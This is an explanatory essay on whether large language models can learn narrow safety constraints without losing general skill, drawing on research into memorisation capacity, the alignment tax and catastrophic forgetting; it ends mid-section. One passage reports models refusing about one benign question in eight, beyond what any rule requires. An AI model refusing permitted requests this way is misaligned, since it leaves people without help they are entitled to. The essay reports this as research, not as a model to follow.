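# Can a large neural network learn a narrow behavioural constraint without losing general skill?

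## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a single model can write computer code, solve mathematics problems and translate between languages. Before release, its developer usually also trains it to follow some rules. For example, the model should refuse when someone asks for help building a bomb, and behave as before on everything else. A rule like this, which changes behaviour on a small and describable set of inputs, is a narrow constraint. The question is whether the model must get worse at code, mathematics or translation to obey it. The worry is that the rule might use adjustable numbers in the network that other skills need, since the network has only a fixed number of them.

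Learning a behavioural constraint can reduce a model's general skill. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, on 10,000 safety examples. Its score on StrongReject, a test built from harmful requests, rose from 44.83 to 90.48, but its score on IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions, fell from 64.33 to 57.30. The cause is unclear from these scores. The model may not have had room for both behaviours, or the training may have damaged something it didn't need to change, and each problem would need a different remedy.

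### Parameters, training and measurement

A network's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers. Most of them are in large matrices, which the network applies one after another to turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pre-training sets the parameters by starting from random values, going through a very large body of text, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. The loss is the error in these predictions, and the gradient is the direction in which the loss changes fastest.

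Developers usually teach a model to refuse certain requests during fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply example answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent.

Fine-tuning can change every parameter, or it can freeze the original ones and train a small addition, as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and uses W + BA in place of W. The number r, called the rank, is how many independent directions of change the addition allows. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 addition has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many.

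Researchers judge the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and sometimes with the KL divergence between the model before and after training. If p(x) is the old model's probability for each continuation x and q(x) is the new model's, the divergence is the sum over all x of p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model gives less probability to text that was likely under the old one. A model's phrasing can change enough to produce a large divergence without lowering its benchmark scores. The model can also lose a skill that none of the benchmarks test.

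### Overparameterised for what?

A network is overparameterised for a dataset when it has more parameters than it needs to fit that dataset. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) uses the working rule that a network is overparameterised when it has more learnable parameters than training examples.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known demonstration that a neural network can memorise random labels. The experiment used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and gave every picture a random label. No pattern connected pictures to labels, so the network could only memorise them. An image network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures, with no change to the training settings. On new pictures it scored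 9.78 per cent, about chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training and classified 85.75 per cent of new pictures correctly. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on about a million randomly labelled pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on n distinct examples of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to project the examples to distinct points on a line, then gives each of n hidden units a threshold just below one example. Each example activates only its own unit and those with lower thresholds, so setting the n output weights one at a time, from the lowest example up, can give every example its label. For CIFAR10 (n = 50,000 and d = 3,072), the total is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth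 as many as the image network had.

A network that can memorise 50,000 arbitrary facts has more capacity than the true labels require, because those follow patterns that take less to describe. But this experiment replaced the real labels with random ones, so it does not show that one network can learn both. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing that when they randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted every training picture, but their error on new pictures rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the fraction grew. Their skill suffered even though they had the capacity to fit every exception, presumably because the wrong labels misled them and fewer right ones remained to learn from. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes this result as a puzzle that is still open, because classical theory ties good performance on new data to a limited ability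 to fit noise.

Whether a language model is over-parameterised depends on the dataset. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) note in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that people routinely tune hundreds of millions of parameters on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) describes BERT-large, an early language model with 345 million parameters, as over-parameterised for its fine-tuning datasets, and reports that twenty extra passes through a small one barely changed its performance.

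In pre-training, tokens far outnumber parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, about 7 terabytes. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By contrast, the safety training that Sun and colleagues ran used about 4 million tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters would have about 2,000 parameters per token. The file size also overstates how much the model can memorize, because Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of only about 3.6 bits per parameter.

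Whether a large model is overparameterised depends on the dataset. A model that is overparameterised for its safety examples may still have no unused parameters, because pre-training has already set all of them.

### The two arguments

The optimistic argument starts from the abundance of parameters per safety example:

1. A large network has far more parameters than it needs to fit the examples that define a narrow constraint.
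2. Many different settings of the parameters therefore satisfy the constraint equally well.
3. At least one of those settings lies close to the network's present one and gives practically the same outputs on everything else.
4. Training can find such a setting.
5. So the network can obey the constraint at no cost in general skill.

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) relied on the middle of this argument, reasoning that overparameterisation makes it likely that a new task has a solution near the solution to an old one. They were right to claim only that this is likely, because premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2.

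We can treat each old behaviour the network must keep, and each new one it must acquire, as an equation that a small change in the parameters has to satisfy. Suppose there are P parameters, m independent equations for the old skills and k for the new rule. If all m + k equations are independent, which requires m + k to be no larger than P, then some small change satisfies all of them to a first approximation. Premise 1 does not guarantee this, because it requires only that k be much smaller than P. It doesn't limit m, which 15 trillion tokens of text could make very large. The optimist therefore needs general skill to constrain much less than the whole network, or the errors to be spread so thinly over old behaviour that nobody can detect them.

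The pessimistic argument starts from the pre-training text:

1. A network with finitely many parameters can store only a finite amount of information, say C bits.
2. Its pre-training text contains far more than C bits worth storing, so a well-trained network has no unused storage.
3. A new constraint takes some information, say k bits, that the network did not already hold.
4. Storing those k bits means overwriting something else.
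5. So every constraint costs the network something.

Premise 1 is safe. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how training fills a network, and the length of the training text does not establish it. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, k may be tiny compared with C. A model that can already recognise a request about bombs and already knows how people decline politely may need to learn little more than the link between the two. Second, the overwritten bits need not belong to any skill. They could instead hold a partly memorised paragraph from a web page.

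A reader could therefore nearly accept both arguments and conclude that learning a narrow constraint reduces general skill, but by too little for any benchmark to detect. The remaining disagreement is about how large k is relative to C and how much of C is in use. Premise 4 of the optimistic argument is a separate issue, since a solution that sacrifices little general skill is of no use if ordinary training doesn't find it.

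The pessimist's case is stronger if constraints accumulate. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) built a toy model in which each corrected failure uses two units of a budget proportional to the network's size N, and the number of failures to correct in each round grows as a power of N. When the exponent exceeds 1, the remaining share of the budget stays above a fixed floor only if the network's growth keeps accelerating. Canale chose the numbers for illustration and states that corrections in real training do not lock weights. The result therefore depends on the assumption that corrections draw on a shared budget, which the toy model does not test.

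### Three causes of lost skill

The loss of general skill is commonly called the alignment tax, or in some papers the safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In an early experiment, reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) ran the same tests on models with and without an alignment measure. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score after. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry also counts developer time and extra computing, but lost skill is the part that bears on capacity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, concludes that safety and usefulness should be measured together and that the evidence does not justify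 assuming the loss is unavoidable.

A subtraction says nothing about mechanism, and three quite different mechanisms can produce the same drop.

**Displacement** is the loss of a skill because the network is too small to hold both the skill and the constraint, whatever the training method. The most likely example comes from multilingual training. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual models of up to 8 billion parameters, found that adding languages to the training mix reduces performance, and that using a larger model offsets this loss more effectively than adding training text. But a language, with its vocabulary, grammar and facts, requires a network to learn far more than a refusal does.

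**Interference** is the loss of an old skill caused by training on a new one, even though the network has room for both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled in one fixed way, then trained it on digits shuffled in another. Performance on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. They note that this kind of forgetting does not occur when training interleaves the tasks. When they slowed changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task, a network of the same size retained both skills.

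**Built-in conflict** arises when obeying the constraint rules out the skilled behaviour. Askell and colleagues point out that being helpful to the user must conflict with being harmless to others when the user wants help with something harmful. If a benchmark awards points for answering such requests, any model that refuses them will lose points, however large it is.

These definitions imply tests for telling the three problems apart. Adding parameters should fix displacement, and a better training procedure at the same size should fix interference. Neither change should fix a built-in conflict.

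The same-size test is more telling, because a single network with both the skill and the constraint shows that both fit. Sun and colleagues ran a version of it. They computed gradients on a little general-purpose data, then removed the part of each safety update that lay along those gradients, since that part threatened the old abilities. With the same model and the same safety examples, the IFEval score was 63.03 instead of 57.30, which recovers about four fifths of the loss. A shortage of room therefore did not cause most of that drop. The comparison is not perfectly even, since the StrongReject score was also lower, at 87.37 instead of 90.48. On AdvGLUE, which tests robustness to deliberately altered text, the score had fallen from 77.55 to 69.48 and recovered only to 69.72. Displacement could explain the remaining loss, but so could interference along directions that the general-purpose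 data missed. Sun and colleagues do not claim that the loss of general skill has a single cause.

The size test is easier to misread, because a loss of skill that shrinks as models grow can have causes other than displacement. Askell and colleagues gave models of increasing size a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models worse and improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Displacement would predict the same pattern, since larger models have more room, but a prompt changes no parameters and so cannot have pushed anything out of them. Askell and colleagues suppose that the prompt confused the smaller models.

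A loss of skill that doesn't depend on model size can be just as ambiguous. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) put questions about 16 countries to a range of models and found that instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the benign ones. Across 17 models of known size, the gap between the two rates showed no detectable relation to parameter count (a correlation of 0.169, p = 0.517), though a sample this small could miss a moderate one. In some cases the model refused while its internal probabilities still matched the answers people had given, so the knowledge was still in the network. That fits a built-in conflict, in which a rule against sensitive topics forbids the answers the test requires. But the gap also widened from one stage of training to the next, which suggests that models trained differently would refuse less, and a narrow rule about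 sensitive topics doesn't require a model to refuse one benign question in eight. Strictly speaking, the conflict is only the loss that would remain if the model refused exactly the requests the rule covers.

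## How much information a network can store

Displacement can happen only in a network that has run out of storage capacity, and counting the network's possible settings gives an upper limit on that capacity. Suppose a network has p parameters, each stored in b bits. It then has 2^(pb) possible settings, so it can compute at most 2^(pb) different functions. Now fix N inputs and give each a random yes-or-no label. There are 2^N possible labellings, and a network that can reproduce any of them needs a different setting for each. N can therefore be no larger than pb, which means the network can store at most pb bits.

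A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, which is the size of its file. The true limit is somewhat lower because many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the output.

The bound holds only for data that the network's designer could not have predicted. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a designer who knew the dataset in advance could build the answers into the architecture, and the network would need no trainable parameters. Experiments on capacity therefore use randomly generated data.

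### Memorising with very few parameters

Some theorems seem to beat this bound. The network in Zhang and colleagues' construction grows linearly with the number of examples, but Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √N parameters are enough to memorise N examples. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a thousand parameters would be enough for a million examples. The theorem applies to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, and it assumes that the examples are at least some minimum distance apart.

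The construction packs many labels into each parameter. The network first projects the examples onto a line, keeping them at least two units apart, and divides the line into roughly √N intervals with roughly √N examples in each. For each interval, Vardi and colleagues use two very long whole numbers as weights. One contains the rounded positions of all the examples in the interval, and the other contains their labels in the same order. Given an input, the network selects the two numbers for its interval, extracts the positions one at a time until one matches the input, and outputs the label stored at the same place.

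A number that holds √N labels needs at least √N bits. √N parameters of that length have N bits in total, exactly what the counting bound requires. In the example above, each of the thousand parameters would have to be about a thousand bits long. With ordinary 16-bit parameters, a network needs at least 62,500 parameters to store a million yes-or-no labels. Vardi and colleagues show that this trade-off between the number of parameters and their length is general. For any ε between 0 and ½, a network with N^(1−ε) parameters needs about N^ε bits in each, again ignoring logarithmic factors. A network with fewer than √N parameters cannot store N labels, however long the parameters are.

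Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) extended the result to transformers, the architecture of current language models, in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and uses self-attention layers to move information between positions. If each of N sequences has one label to memorise, as in predicting the next token, about √N parameters are enough, and the length of the sequences hardly matters. If every token in sequences of length n has its own label, about √(nN) parameters are enough. Each parameter again needs many bits, and they check that the total comes to about N bits in the first case and nN in the second.

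These proofs show that a suitable setting of the parameters exists by constructing it directly from the data. Training would have to reach that setting through small adjustments, and a 16-bit parameter can't represent a number with a thousand significant bits. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training could reach such a solution. So the theorems give no reason to expect more than b bits per parameter, and an experiment is needed to find out how much training stores.

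### Counting stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information a network can store using biographies of invented people. A program gives each person a name drawn at random from 160 million possibilities, along with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun. It then writes a short biography, picking one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. The biography also mentions the city where the person works, which adds no information because the employer determines it.

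The program chooses each person's details at random, so the information content is known exactly. There are 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. The base-2 logarithm of their product is 47.6, so each person has 47.6 bits of information besides the name. The model must also learn which of the 160 million possible names occur, which adds about 7.3 bits per name in a dataset of a million people. The whole dataset therefore holds roughly 55 million bits.

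To measure how much of this information a model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li add up its loss on the names and attribute values, ignoring the filler words around them. The loss measures how many bits are still missing. For example, all 8 bits for a person's employer are missing if the model gives the true employer a probability of 1/263, which is no better than chance, and none are missing if the probability is 1. Subtracting the missing bits from the total gives the number stored, and dividing that by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that, apart from small correction terms, no network can reach the same loss on random biographies with fewer bits in its parameters than the number stored.

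The models tested had 1 million to 500 million parameters and were mostly in the style of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter at every dataset size, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. An appearance can be in any wording, so a single pass through a large body of text may contain a common fact thousands of times and a rare one once. How much a network stores therefore depends on its training as well as its size.

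The design of the network mattered less. After 1,000 exposures, two newer designs (LLaMA and Mistral) came close to 2 bits per parameter. So did a GPT-2 model without its feed-forward layers, the layers researchers commonly thought stored facts. At 100 exposures, the newer designs fell behind by a factor of about 1.3. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. One version used 8.8 per cent of its parameters on each token, but its capacity averaged over all its parameters was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's.

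Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models with 16-bit numbers, then rounded the finished parameters to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on how much the models stored, so they held 2 bits of facts per 8-bit parameter, a quarter of what the counting bound allows. Rounding to 4 bits cut this to 0.7 bits per parameter. The bound would still allow 2 bits of facts in a 4-bit parameter, so the loss probably comes from the rounding method. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

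A model can't always use the information it stores. To test whether models could, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about one half of the people, then asked about the other half. Most models could answer questions about nearly as many people as they could recite biographies for, though those at the capacity limit did about 1.2 times worse. This result depended on training with varied wordings of each biography. When each person had a single fixed biography, models stored almost as many bits per parameter, but the researchers' earlier work had found that models trained this way could answer almost none of the questions.

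### Counting random tokens

A model trained on biographies has to use some of its parameters for the English rather than the facts. Morris and colleagues avoided this complication by training on sequences with no pattern, which gave them their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.

To measure how much a network can store, researchers trained GPT-2-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random data for a million steps. They drew each token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a dataset of N sequences of 64 tokens contains N × 64 × 11 bits. They then computed how many bits it would take to write down the dataset for someone who already had the trained model. A token to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits. If the model gives the right token a probability of ½, for example, that token takes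 1 bit instead of 11, so the model has stored the other 10. The total saving across all tokens is the information stored. Because the data are random, none of it can come from learning a general pattern.

Morris and colleagues repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The models memorised the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. The maximum amount stored is the model's measured capacity.

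One of their checks makes a convenient worked example. They kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied the length, using a model with about 660,000 parameters:

- With 4 tokens per sequence, the dataset holds 4,096 × 4 × 11 = 180,224 bits. The model stored about 173,000 of them, or 96 per cent.
- With 64 tokens, the dataset holds 2.88 million bits, and the model stored 2.29 million.
- With 256 tokens, the dataset holds 11.5 million bits, and the model stored only 2.44 million.

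The last step quadrupled the data but raised the amount stored by less than 7 per cent. About half of that increase came from the model being slightly larger, because it needs extra parameters to handle longer sequences. This larger model stored 2.44 million bits in 692,000 parameters, or 3.5 bits per parameter.

Across sixteen combinations of depth and width, models trained in bf16, a 16-bit number format, stored a mean of 3.51 bits per parameter, with individual results between 2.86 and 3.94. In fp32, a 32-bit format, the mean was 3.83. Doubling the number of bits per parameter thus increased storage by about 9 per cent. The models used roughly 22 per cent of the counting bound in bf16 and 12 per cent in fp32.

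Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, since training may miss the best setting of the parameters. In one series of runs, the model trained on the largest dataset had stored only a little over half of the plateau amount when training stopped, and they expect that more passes through the data would have brought it closer to the plateau. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other data, architectures or training methods. Applying 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with 8 billion parameters means extrapolating to a model 400 times larger than the largest in the random-token experiments.

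### Why the figures differ

A third estimate was much lower, at 0.785 bits per parameter (95 per cent interval 0.766 to 0.825). It comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), which studies when small transformers memorise and when they find a general rule. Song and Ye adapted the same method, training on random four-token inputs, each given one of 115 labels at random.

| Experiment | What the network had to store | Parameters | Training | Bits per parameter |
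|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Attributes of invented people, written in English | 1 million to 500 million | 1,000 exposures (100 exposures) | about 2 (about 1) |
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of random sequences | about 100,000 to 20 million | 1 million steps | 3.51 in bf16, 3.83 in fp32 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per four-token input | about 5,500 to 21,000 | at most 5,000 passes, with weight decay and dropout | 0.785 |

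The models' tiny size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The smallest model that Morris and colleagues tested had about 80,000 parameters and stored 3.93 bits per parameter in bf16, which was above their average. The training settings seem to matter more. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which shrank every parameter by a thousandth at each step, and dropout, which switched off a random fifth of the signals in part of the network. Practitioners use both to discourage memorisation. Song and Ye also trained for fewer steps, at most about 95,000 on the largest dataset, compared with a million for Morris and colleagues.

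The data may matter too. In the four-token task, the network has to distinguish each input from thousands of others to retrieve a single label worth 6.8 bits. A 64-token random sequence carries 704 bits, so recognising it may take less effort per bit stored. All of this is conjecture, because Song and Ye did not re-measure capacity with different settings. They use 0.785 as a yardstick for their own models and describe the underlying measurements as storage achieved, without claiming that this is the most the architecture could hold.

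The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits has a few likely causes. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, but the model also has to learn the sentences around them and retrieve each fact however the sentence is worded. The random sequences were also repeated far more often than the biographies, which had at most 1,000 exposures. A model with 6.9 million parameters reaches its limit at about 36,000 random sequences, so over a million steps of 2,048 sequences, each one appears more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would have raised their figure much, but they did not report a longer run.

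The capacity C in the pessimist's argument depends on the training procedure and the kind of data, so none of these numbers is a constant of neural networks. Measured values so far range from under 1 to about 4 bits per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the range from 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter would mean a capacity of 16 to 29 billion bits.

### Facts add up, skills are shared

All three measurements use arbitrary facts. Learning one invented person's birthday doesn't help in guessing another's, so the bits needed to store each fact add up. Li (2026), a different Li from Allen-Zhu's co-author, builds on this property in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. If we know only that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025, specifying the exact year takes about 9 bits, and reasoning can't supply them.

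A skill is different because one procedure can produce any number of answers. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100. Storing the answer's 31 digits would take about 103 bits if they were random, but a model that can multiply reliably doesn't need to store them.

Song and Ye saw this happen in training. Their main task was division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a prime p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 113 there are 12,656 possible problems, and the models trained on half of them. By their count, the answers to that half contain about 43,000 bits, which would take about 55,000 parameters to memorise at 0.785 bits per parameter. Yet slightly smaller models learned the training problems almost perfectly and also got nearly all of the other half right, so they had found something more compact than the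 table of answers. They were still far larger than the rule would seem to require, since a person can write it in one line. The size at which a network learns a skill is therefore a poor guide to how much information the skill contains.

Some evidence suggests that the same difference holds in large models. Li wrote 1,400 increasingly obscure factual questions, chosen so that the answers had to be recalled rather than worked out, and tested a wide range of language models on those that survived filtering. Across 93 models with published sizes, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Newer models showed no detectable advantage over older ones of the same size. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter on general benchmarks doubles every three and a half months. This suggests that developers have learned to fit skills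 into fewer parameters but can't do the same for facts.

I put only moderate weight on this because it is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its questions measure accuracy rather than bits.

Its scores also understate how much information heavily safety-trained models store, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Li estimates that refusals can lower measured accuracy by tens of percentage points.

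Bits per parameter can therefore show that a body of facts is too large for a network, but they don't show how much capacity a skill needs. A new skill may need few extra bits if it reuses procedures the network already has. Similarly, the effect of overwriting depends on what the lost bits encoded. A thousand bits could hold the biographies of about twenty invented people, or part of a multiplication procedure that thousands of answers rely on.

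## How full a trained model is

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If its training text has 15 trillion tokens, and each token carries one bit that a fluent reader could not have guessed, the text holds 15 trillion bits, about 520 times what the model can store. Memorising all of it would take more than 4 trillion parameters. One bit per token is a low assumption. Morris and colleagues give the size of such a text as 7 terabytes, or 3.7 bits per token, so the assumption already allows for nearly fourfold compression.

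The model is therefore not overparameterised for its pre-training text, but it may not be full either, because training may not use all of its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about half as much when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, so a model could in principle finish training on 15 trillion tokens with some of its capacity unused.

### When the text no longer fits

Morris and colleagues repeated their capacity experiment on deduplicated web text. Real text has patterns, so they had to separate memorised details from general knowledge of the language. They compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text, and counted as memorised only the advantage, in bits, that the first model had in predicting its own training sequences.

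The models memorised more as the dataset grew, until it held more bits than they could store, at roughly 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens. Beyond that point, memorisation of individual sequences fell. Predictions on new text had been getting worse as the dataset approached the models' capacity, but now they improved quickly. One theory from Morris and colleagues is that a model without room to store each sequence separately has to store what the sequences have in common.

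The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence to see whether they would reproduce the rest. Models trained on very small datasets always did, but those trained on large datasets succeeded no more often than on sequences they had never seen, so their remaining successes came from predictable text. In another test, a simple classifier used a model's loss to predict whether a sequence had been in its training data. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters trained on 19 million sequences, the classifier scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. With 171 million training sequences, it scored 0.55.

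Web text that hasn't been deduplicated contains passages that appear thousands of times, and a model may well memorise those. But most of what a large model stores must be patterns and frequently repeated facts, because it has no room for the rest.

There is some evidence that the storage for facts is in use. Li found no detectable gain in the recall of rare facts between older and newer models of the same size, even though developers trained the newer ones for much longer. Llama-2-7B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and its successor Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. If the older models had left much of their storage empty, the newer ones should have filled more of it and recalled more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because developers may have used the extra tokens for code and mathematics instead of obscure facts.

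### Rounding, pruning and removing layers

The main evidence that trained models have spare capacity is that people can remove a lot from them. Developers routinely shrink finished models by quantisation, rounding each parameter to fewer bits. Morris and colleagues note that others have rounded models to fewer than 2 bits per parameter and kept much of their usefulness. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a model with 60 million parameters on 24 billion tokens, then rounded it from 16 bits to 4, which shrank the file by three quarters. Its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.14, and models of this size reach losses of around 3.4.

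Being able to shrink a model's file by three quarters through rounding is poor evidence that the model has spare capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did almost no harm to their models, even those already at the measured limit of 2 bits per parameter. Rounding first removes numerical precision that training had not used for storage.

Pruning is a better test because it takes whole parameters away. In *PackNet* (2017), Mallya and Lazebnik trained an image network on one task, removed some of its weights, and trained the freed weights on another task while leaving the first task's weights unchanged. They repeated this for several tasks, keeping a mask for each that recorded which weights it used. They report a minimal drop in performance on the earlier tasks and accuracy comparable to that of networks trained separately. The method worked on VGG-16, which they call relatively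 roomy, and on more compact designs.

This shows directly that a trained network can have room to learn new tasks without harming the old ones. It is limited evidence about language models, because image networks train on much less data for their size. A typical image network trains on about a million labelled pictures, and Zhang and colleagues had already shown that such networks can memorise most of a million random labels. An image network that has learned the true labels therefore has plenty of capacity left. A language model trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter may have much less.

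Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer of a model near its capacity limit could leave far fewer facts than if every layer held an equal share. In a 12-layer model, for instance, equal shares would leave eleven twelfths of the facts. They compare the stored knowledge to a safe with a combination lock. However, they left the experiment out of the paper and give no figures. The facts might also have survived in the other layers in a form the shortened model could no longer retrieve.

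### Useless text

If a model's storage is limited, training it on junk should leave less room for useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li seem to have found this. They trained a model on biographies, with one eighth of the training tokens describing a limited set of people (the useful facts) and seven eighths describing people drawn from a pool of 100 million (the junk). They measured how many bits the model stored about the useful people only.

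| Junk in the other seven eighths | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful bits stored, compared with 100 appearances and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 100 million people | 100 | one twentieth |
| The same | 300 | one third |
| The same | 600 | two thirds |
| The same | 1,000 | about three quarters |
| The same, with a special token before each useful biography | 100 | half |
| The same, with the special token | 300 | equal |
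| Biographies of only 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | 100 | equal |

Junk taking the place of useful facts can't explain the twentyfold loss in the first row, because the model stored hardly any junk. With 50,000 useful people and 100 appearances of each useful fact, the average junk person appeared less than once in the whole run. Allen-Zhu and Li call what the model learned about junk people negligible.

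They describe the effect as slower learning, which fits the recovery with longer training. Each batch of junk probably pushed the parameters towards names and dates that would not come up again, which disturbed facts the model had only partly learned. If so, the special token helps by letting the model treat the two kinds of text differently. The token works like a web address at the top of a page, and the model received no other hint about which text was worth learning. At 100 appearances, the token raised the useful bits stored from a twentieth to a half with the same number of parameters and the same amount of junk, so the model already had room for them.

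Longer training did not remove the whole loss. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the model trained with junk stored about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 for a model trained without it. Displacement could explain part of that gap, but the experiment is mostly evidence about how training effort is distributed, and it is weaker evidence of a storage shortage than it first appears.

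### Longer training, more fragile models

The other evidence for tightness comes from what happens when someone changes a finished model. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the parameters. They found that the resulting rise in loss, δ, follows this formula:

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

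Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits left in each parameter, while C, a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The values of a and b were similar, so the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter. Rounding did less damage to larger models trained on the same data. When a small model had been trained on enough text and the rounding was coarse enough, more training made the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model compresses more information into its weights as it trains on more data, so disturbing those weights does more harm.

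Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training models to be helpful and harmless. Before fine-tuning, the versions pre-trained on more text were always better. After fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2 per cent lower on standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and up to 3 per cent lower on following instructions. Its results matched those of a version with half as much pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

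The effect did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens. This may be only because the model hadn't trained for long enough, since 3 trillion tokens are about 430 per parameter for that model and 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen about 1,900 per parameter, which is closer to the 1-billion-parameter model's ratio.

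To study the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Early in training, the models improved faster than this damage grew, but later the damage grew faster.

They also proved that this happens in a simple network that learns a linear map as the product of two d by d matrices. The network learns the map's components one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Learning a component of size σ reduces the error by σ², but noise of variance γ² in the matrices adds an error of about 2dγ²σ, because the weights that carry the component multiply the noise. Once σ falls below 2dγ², each new component therefore adds more error under noise than it removes.

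This network has 2d² parameters for a map with d² entries, and it could represent the whole map exactly. A model can therefore become more fragile with training even when it has enough capacity.

### Lack of room, or sensitivity?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the capacity explanation is incomplete. According to that explanation, a model of fixed size can't fit both its pre-training text and its fine-tuning data, so the better it fits the first, the more of that fit it must lose to fit the second. Their alternative explanation is based on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pre-training, so a version trained on more text has usually also been trained at a lower rate.

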